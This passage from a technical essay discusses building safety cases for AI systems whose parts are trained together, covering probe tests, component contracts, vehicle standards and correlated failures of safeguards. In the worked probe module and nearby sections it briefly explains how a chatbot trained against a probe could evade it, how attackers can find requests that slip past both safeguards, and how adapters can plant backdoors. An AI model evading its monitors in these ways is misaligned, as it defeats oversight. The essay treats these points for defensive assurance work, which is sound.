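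The chatbot detects 68% of the hazards in these photographs, gives false warnings for 22% of the repaired sites, and bases many of its warnings on the right part of the picture. This claim is much narrower than the original, and one could not have inferred any of it from the score of 0.95.

### The minimum test for each conclusion

All of these tests need the deployed weights and realistic inputs, unless the conclusion is explicitly about another version.

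| Conclusion | Minimum test |
|---|---|
| The part contains the information | An own probe that succeeds on fresh inputs |
| The part represents the property and not just an obvious cue | An own probe that beats an input-only baseline on inputs matched for the cue |
| An old probe still works | The unchanged probe against an own probe, with false alarms counted at the threshold in use |
| Training removed the information | Own probes before and after training on the same inputs, plus a more flexible classifier if the second probe fails |
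| A probe predicts the system's behaviour | Labels from the deployed system's own behaviour |
| The system uses the information | A change at the interface that alters the output more than control changes of the same size |
| The system ignores the information | Changes at several layers and positions that leave the output alone, plus another change that is known to affect it |
| Two versions of a part are interchangeable | A direct swap with no joining layer, scored on the system's real task |
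| Two versions hold compatible information in different coordinates | A stitch with a simple linear layer, compared with a direct swap and an untrained network |
| A reward model can teach the task | Several new policies trained on the frozen reward model and graded by some other measure |

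## How should a safety case treat parts that were trained together?

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers have long written them for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants, and AI developers have begun to do the same. Large systems have too many parts for a single argument, so engineers often divide the case into modules that different teams can write, check and reuse. Joint training makes the case harder to divide, because retraining one component can invalidate a module about another.

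### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds safety cases from claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this chatbot does not reveal details from identity documents". Evidence might be the results of testing the chatbot on photographs of such documents. The argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim, such as the reasons to think the test photographs resemble the ones customers will send.

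Lee, Zhu and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and developed templates for common situations. A company can reuse a template for a different system by substituting its own claim and evidence. A finished safety case combines several such modules. The researchers write that each "can be updated independently" while remaining traceable to the overall claim.

They don't discuss components trained together, which may be impossible to update independently. They warn that a model's behaviour depends heavily on its prompts and tools, and that suppliers may change a model without notice. They recommend comparing the new system with the old one after an update, and monitoring safety indicators while the system is in use. These checks could reveal that retraining had caused harm, but not which modules were out of date.

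One of their argument types is that a system is safe because a similar system has been safe. Their example is a diagnostic tool with the same model architecture and data checks as one that hospitals have used safely for two years. This kind of argument is especially risky for jointly trained parts, because two image encoders that start with identical weights can end up quite different after joint training.

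### Contracts between components

In *A modular risk concept for complex systems*, McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025) describe a method they developed at DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, for an autonomous ferry. They first tried to write a single safety case for the ferry's navigation. That case needed too many steps with too many dependencies, and the companies responsible for different parts didn't necessarily want to share all the details.

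They therefore gave each component an *assume-guarantee contract*, written K = (A, G). The component promises G as long as the assumptions A about its surroundings hold. The main contracts for the ferry are roughly these:

| Component | Assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | Obstacles look and behave as expected for the location | Supplies data on obstacles and on the ferry's own state |
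| Motion planning | The route is valid, the data are complete, and the positioning system follows instructions | Supplies the next target that keeps the ferry safe |
| Dynamic positioning | It receives a target | Moves the ferry to that target |

The safety case has one module for each contract and one for each link between contracts. For each contract, an assessor checks whether the guarantee could fail even if every assumption held. For each link, the assessor checks whether one component could meet its guarantee while another component's assumption was false. For example, the awareness system might be guaranteed to provide data only on obstacles longer than two metres, while the planner's assumption is that it receives data on every obstacle. The developers would then have to improve the awareness system or change the planner so that it works without the missing data.

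McGeorge and Glomsrud don't discuss joint training either, but their modules for links are a natural place to deal with it. A module could, for instance, include the assumption that the planner works only with one particular version of the awareness system. This would remove much of the method's appeal, since it is meant to let companies assess components in any order and buy them ready-made. McGeorge and Glomsrud also note that nobody can be sure the list of assumptions is complete without thorough knowledge of the whole system. Training may introduce important assumptions that no engineer chose.

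### Components assessed before the system exists

Car makers already use components that weren't developed for a particular vehicle. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, calls such a component a *safety element out of context*. Renesas, a chip maker that develops most of its safety products this way, explains that a customer can use one if the assumptions behind its design prove valid during integration.

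In *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues apply safety contracts to software that moves a lifting arm to a preset position in two construction machines. The developers first assume what the rest of the machine will be like, then derive requirements and write contracts. *Strong* contracts must hold in every machine, while *weak* contracts cover behaviour that depends on the machine, such as the accuracy of an algorithm that is sensitive to the arm's physical properties. Test results are attached to the contract they support, and the contract's assumptions record the test conditions.

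Šljivo and colleagues warn that safety is a property of the whole system, so something harmless in one machine may matter in another. If the component or the system's design is modified, all the component's contracts need to be reassessed. They also describe an incomplete contract that guarantees a certain timing but omits the compiler settings that affect it. A contract for a neural network could similarly omit how coarsely the product rounds the network's weights.

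A published image encoder could be a safety element out of context if the product keeps it frozen. Its developer could list the required image size, how images must be prepared, and the kinds of photograph the encoder was tested on, and the buyer could check each item. If the buyer trains the encoder further, jointly with a language model, the encoder in the product is no longer the one the developer tested. The buyer can reuse the list of requirements and the test procedures, but not the test results.

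### Working out what a neural network has to guarantee

Engineers can sometimes calculate what one component's design must assume about another. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for an experimental system that steers aircraft along taxiways. A neural network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the plane's distance from the centre line and its angle to that line. A conventional controller then steers the plane left, right or straight ahead. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and within 35 degrees of its direction.

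The researchers couldn't prove much about the network directly, because it is complicated and nobody can model every image the camera might take. They therefore split the system into M₁, the controller and the plane's movement, and M₂, the camera and the network. With P for the safety requirement and A for an assumption about M₂, they used this rule:

if M₁ satisfies P whenever A holds, and M₂ satisfies A, then M₁ and M₂ together satisfy P.

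To find A, they let the network's estimates take any value and traced which sequences of estimates could lead M₁ into an unsafe state. Excluding exactly those sequences gives the *weakest assumption*. A network is safe with this controller if and only if it satisfies that assumption.

The assumption allows many errors. Suppose the plane is at least 2.7 metres right of the centre line and pointing more than about 12 degrees to the right. The network may report both correctly, or it may wrongly report either that the plane is on the centre line or that it is pointing straight ahead, but it must not make both mistakes. Each of the three permitted estimates makes the controller turn left, so the difference between them doesn't affect safety.

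With three ranges each for position and angle, the model of M₁ had 99 states and the assumption had 7. With 101 ranges for position, the model had 92,709 states and the assumption had 301, and the calculation took 82 seconds on a laptop. The assumptions depend only on the estimates, because a real plane that already knew its exact position wouldn't need the network.

Proving that the network always satisfies the assumption was still infeasible, so the researchers turned the assumption into a monitor that stops the system when the estimates violate it. In their model, this guaranteed that the plane stayed safe. They then used the network's error rates on 11,108 images to estimate the probability that the monitor would step in during a run. This probability approached 1 as the run got longer, though more slowly for a more accurate version of the network. The guarantee therefore requires sometimes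 stopping the plane, and it depends on how well the simplified model describes the controller and the plane.

Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated the assumption without examining the network, so retraining the network doesn't change the assumption. This works because the interface consists of a distance and an angle, whose meanings stay fixed during training. Changing the controller would require a new calculation, which is quick here. The calculation would be much harder if the controller were also a large neural network, because nobody could write it out as 99 states. The researchers leave systems with several learned components to future work.

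### What the vehicle standard requires

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800, extends the older vehicle standards to AI. It focuses on machine learning but, according to ISO, not on the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. Its table of contents has no section on components trained together, although one annex covers identifying software units within systems based on neural networks.

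*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) sets out many of the standard's requirements and applies them to a stop-sign detector. Developers must test the components that can be tested alone, test the assembled AI system, and then confirm that it meets its safety requirements inside the larger system. The standard also covers regular re-evaluation of the safety argument, and revalidation and reapproval after retraining.

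In Hawkins's example, the detector must find a stop sign in 95% of frames where one is within 80 metres, and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position. The developers start with the weights of a network from an autonomous truck, which give them a better starting point because the two vehicles encounter similar scenes. They train the network further and test the result on separate images. None of the evidence for the new detector comes from the truck's test results.

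Engineers have to derive the 95% figure, a step that ISO/PAS 8800 largely takes for granted. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that the standard assumes engineers have already divided the acceptable risk for the vehicle into requirements for the AI component. It argues that they haven't done so for Level 3 vehicles, which drive themselves under some conditions but may ask the driver to take over.

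*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), a widely used method for writing safety arguments about learned components, has a similar gap by design. It argues that a component meets its requirements, and leaves the safety case for the whole system to show that those requirements are right. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies this method to a pedestrian detector in an emergency braking system.

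If developers train a detector and a planner together on a single driving loss, the right requirement for the detector may not exist until training ends, because the planner learns to tolerate some of the detector's errors but not others. The next training run may change which errors it tolerates.

Companies that put language models into cars usually rely on another company to train them. If the provider retrains a model without telling the car maker, the car maker may not know to reassess the contract. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) argues that safety engineers will have to work with model providers in a new way, and finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and a related standard incomplete for language models.

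### Why joint training strains contracts

Contracts need an interface that people can describe. ISO/PAS 8800 calls for developers to define the interfaces of AI components, according to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025). This is fairly easy for Hawkins's detector, which outputs the corners of a box and the name of a sign. A vision-language model's projector outputs thousands of numbers for each image patch, and no document specifies what they should be. Developers can write a partial guarantee, for example that a given probe detects stop signs in this output with 95% accuracy. But the language model may depend on properties of these numbers that the contract doesn't cover.

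Changing one part can also change how the system uses another. In *Hidden technical debt in machine learning systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) named this the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". They explain that if the distribution of one input's values changes, the model may use all its other inputs differently.

A small calculation shows how even an improvement can do this. Suppose a system estimates a distance from a camera and a radar whose errors are independent, with variances v₁ and v₂. The most accurate weighted average gives the radar a weight of

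v₁ / (v₁ + v₂).

If both variances are 1, the radar's weight is one half. If a better camera reduces v₁ to 0.25 and the developers refit the weights, the radar's weight falls to one fifth. The radar hasn't changed, so every test of it alone would give the same result as before. But a safety case that relied on the radar to correct large camera errors would now overestimate how much the radar corrects them.

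Two components can also depend on each other in a circle, with each one's guarantee serving as the other's assumption. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018), an earlier paper from Păsăreanu's group, mentions rules for this case. Suppose a reward model is guaranteed to score accurately as long as the policy writes familiar kinds of answer, and the policy is guaranteed to write familiar kinds of answer as long as the scores are accurate. If the policy drifts towards strange answers and the reward model overrates them, both assumptions are false, and the system has failed even though neither component has broken its contract. To rule this out, the safety case has to show that at least one assumption holds at the start of training, and that each round of training preserves both.

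### When safeguards fail together

Safety cases often rely on several safeguards, each meant to stop what the others miss. Lee, Zhu and colleagues call this a *barrier argument* and describe the safeguards as independent. Suppose a chatbot has two safeguards, and each misses 1% of harmful requests. If the misses are independent, both safeguards miss 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, of harmful requests. If they always miss the same requests, both miss 1%, so the second safeguard adds no protection.

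In general, if each safeguard misses a fraction p of requests and the correlation between their misses is ρ, both miss a fraction

p² + ρ p(1 − p).

| Correlation between misses | Both safeguards miss | Harmful requests missed per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.109% | 1,090 |
| 0.5 | 0.505% | 5,050 |
| 1 | 1% | 10,000 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes joint failures about eleven times as common as they would be with independent safeguards.

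Shared training can easily make the failures of two safeguards correlated. Suppose one safeguard is the chatbot's training to refuse harmful requests, and the other is a probe on the same chatbot's activations. If 0.5% of harmful requests are in a style that the chatbot represents badly, both safeguards may miss all of them. Then, even if their failures were independent on all other requests, about 0.5% of harmful requests would still get past both. Using different training examples for the two safeguards might not help, because both depend on the same representation. Attackers can raise the miss rate by looking for these requests.

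The same problem can occur within one component. Hawkins's detector may miss a stop sign in 5% of frames. If the misses were independent, it would miss a sign in three frames in a row only 0.0125% of the time. But if they all came from the 5% of signs that were badly damaged, it would miss each of those signs in every frame. The detector would meet the 95% requirement in either case.

A low rate of disagreement between two safeguards is weak evidence that each corrects the other's errors. In Lee, Zhu and colleagues' case study, a government used an AI system to replace one of the two people who score bids for contracts. On 200 invented bids, the AI and a person were inconsistent 2.8% of the time, compared with 3.0% for two people. The researchers chose this measure because nobody knows the correct scores, but two reviewers who make exactly the same mistakes would never disagree.

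The direct way to check is to run both safeguards on the same harmful requests and count how many get past both. This takes far more data than testing them separately. If a system passes n representative tests without a failure, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. So it takes about 300 requests to support a claim that one safeguard misses less than 1%, but about 30,000 to support a claim that both miss less than 0.01%. Developers can avoid the larger test by assuming that the safeguards fail independently, but that assumption is often the weakest part of the argument when the safeguards were trained together.

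### A module for a probe

Suppose a company's chatbot answers questions about customers' photographs, and the company doesn't want it to reveal details from identity documents. A linear probe on the projector's output flags photographs of such documents, and the software keeps flagged photographs from reaching the language model. The language model has also been trained to refuse to read out identity documents.

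| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | If a customer uploads an identity document and asks for details, the chatbot reveals them at most 2% of the time |
| Guarantee of the probe | It flags at least 95% of photographs of identity documents |
| Assumption 1 | The encoder and projector have exactly the weights that the company tested |
| Assumption 2 | The product resizes and crops photographs as the test did |
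| Assumption 3 | Customers' documents and cameras resemble those in the test |
| Assumption 4 | Flagged photographs never reach the language model |
| Assumption 5 | Nobody has used the probe's score to train the chatbot |
| Evidence from the part | The probe flags 1,940 of 2,000 new photographs of documents, and 1.5% of ordinary photographs |
| Evidence from the whole | With its real instructions in place, the finished chatbot reveals details from 21 of the same 2,000 documents |

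The last assumption matters because a chatbot trained to lower the probe's score could learn to represent documents in a way the probe doesn't detect. The module includes no claim that the language model uses what the probe detects, because the probe only has to recognise documents and the software handles everything else. The module therefore doesn't need evidence from changing activations at the interface.

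The whole-system test was still essential. Without the probe, the language model revealed details from 160 of the 2,000 documents, or 8%. The probe missed 3% of the documents. If these failures had been independent, the chatbot would have revealed details from 0.24% of the documents, or about 5. It revealed details from 21, because the language model failed to refuse 35% of the documents that the probe missed. Both safeguards depend on the projector's output, and both did badly on worn documents photographed at an angle. The 1.05% rate still supports the claim, since the upper 95% confidence limit is about 1.5%. But a safety case that multiplied the two failure rates would have understated the risk by a factor of four.

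The module also has to list the changes that would make its evidence out of date:

| Change | Evidence from the part | Evidence from the whole |
|---|---|---|
| The language model is retrained while the encoder and projector stay frozen | Still valid | Void |
| The encoder or projector is retrained, alone or with the language model | Void | Void |
| An adapter is added to the language model only | Still valid | Void |
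| The chatbot gets new standing instructions | Still valid | Void |
| The encoder's weights are compressed to save memory | Void | Void |
| The product starts to crop photographs differently | Void | Void |
| Customers from a new country start to use the product | Void for their documents | Void for their documents |
| The probe's score becomes part of a training reward | Void | Void |
| The supplier updates the model without saying what changed | Void until the weights are checked | Void |

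"Void" means the company has to repeat the test, though the probe may still work. Even with a stop-gradient between the language model and the encoder, the company should compare the encoder's weights after every update.

### Should every update require a new test of the whole system?

Sculley and colleagues' principle that changing one part can affect all the others suggests that a safety case should include new tests after joint training, because an assessor can't know in advance which old results still hold. For example, Cao and colleagues' reader module largely stopped following the evidence after joint training. New tests would also measure the finished system, which is what the safety case is about.

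The same example also shows that whole-system tests aren't enough, since the system's accuracy had improved and only a test of the module revealed the problem. Whole-system tests also need very large samples to detect rare failures, and a failed test may not show which part to repair. For the ferry, the positioning system had already been assessed and had a proven record, so McGeorge and Glomsrud could concentrate on the new navigation components instead of analysing thousands of familiar parts again.

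This case for reuse is strong when the component is the same. The ferry's positioning system moves the ferry to its target, whichever planner supplies it. But a jointly trained encoder may have new weights after every update, and its earlier record then belongs to a different component, even if the chatbot's answers have hardly changed.

A company can often rerun a test when its old result no longer applies. Collecting and labelling 2,000 photographs of documents is expensive, but running a new version of the chatbot on them is cheap. A sensible policy would be to repeat the automated tests of both the parts and the whole after every change to the weights, and to keep old results only for components whose weights and inputs haven't changed. The company would still need to add new photographs regularly, because after many updates it might otherwise end up choosing versions that do well on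 those particular 2,000.

The most expensive tests, such as weeks of attacks by human experts, can't be repeated for every small update, so the company has to judge when to require them. It could do so whenever joint training changes a component that a major claim depends on, or whenever the cheaper tests show an unexpected change. The company should then state in the safety case which results come from an older version, and what would happen if they no longer held.

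### Who has to repeat the tests?

Often one company trains a model and another modifies it. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, set out when the second company becomes legally responsible as the provider of the modified model. As a rule of thumb, this happens if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The second company's duties as a provider are then generally limited to the modification. For instance, it has to add information about its changes and new training data to the existing technical documentation.

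This threshold is for assigning legal duties, and it would be a poor test of whether old safety evidence still holds. Training a low-rank adapter normally takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train the original model, but the adapter can introduce a backdoor, and about 2,000 extra training examples were enough to ruin one of Laubrock's probes. A company could therefore invalidate much of a safety case without becoming the model's provider under the guidelines, and the original developer might never learn of the change. The two companies need to agree in advance who will repeat which tests, and the developer needs to tell its customers whenever it changes the weights.
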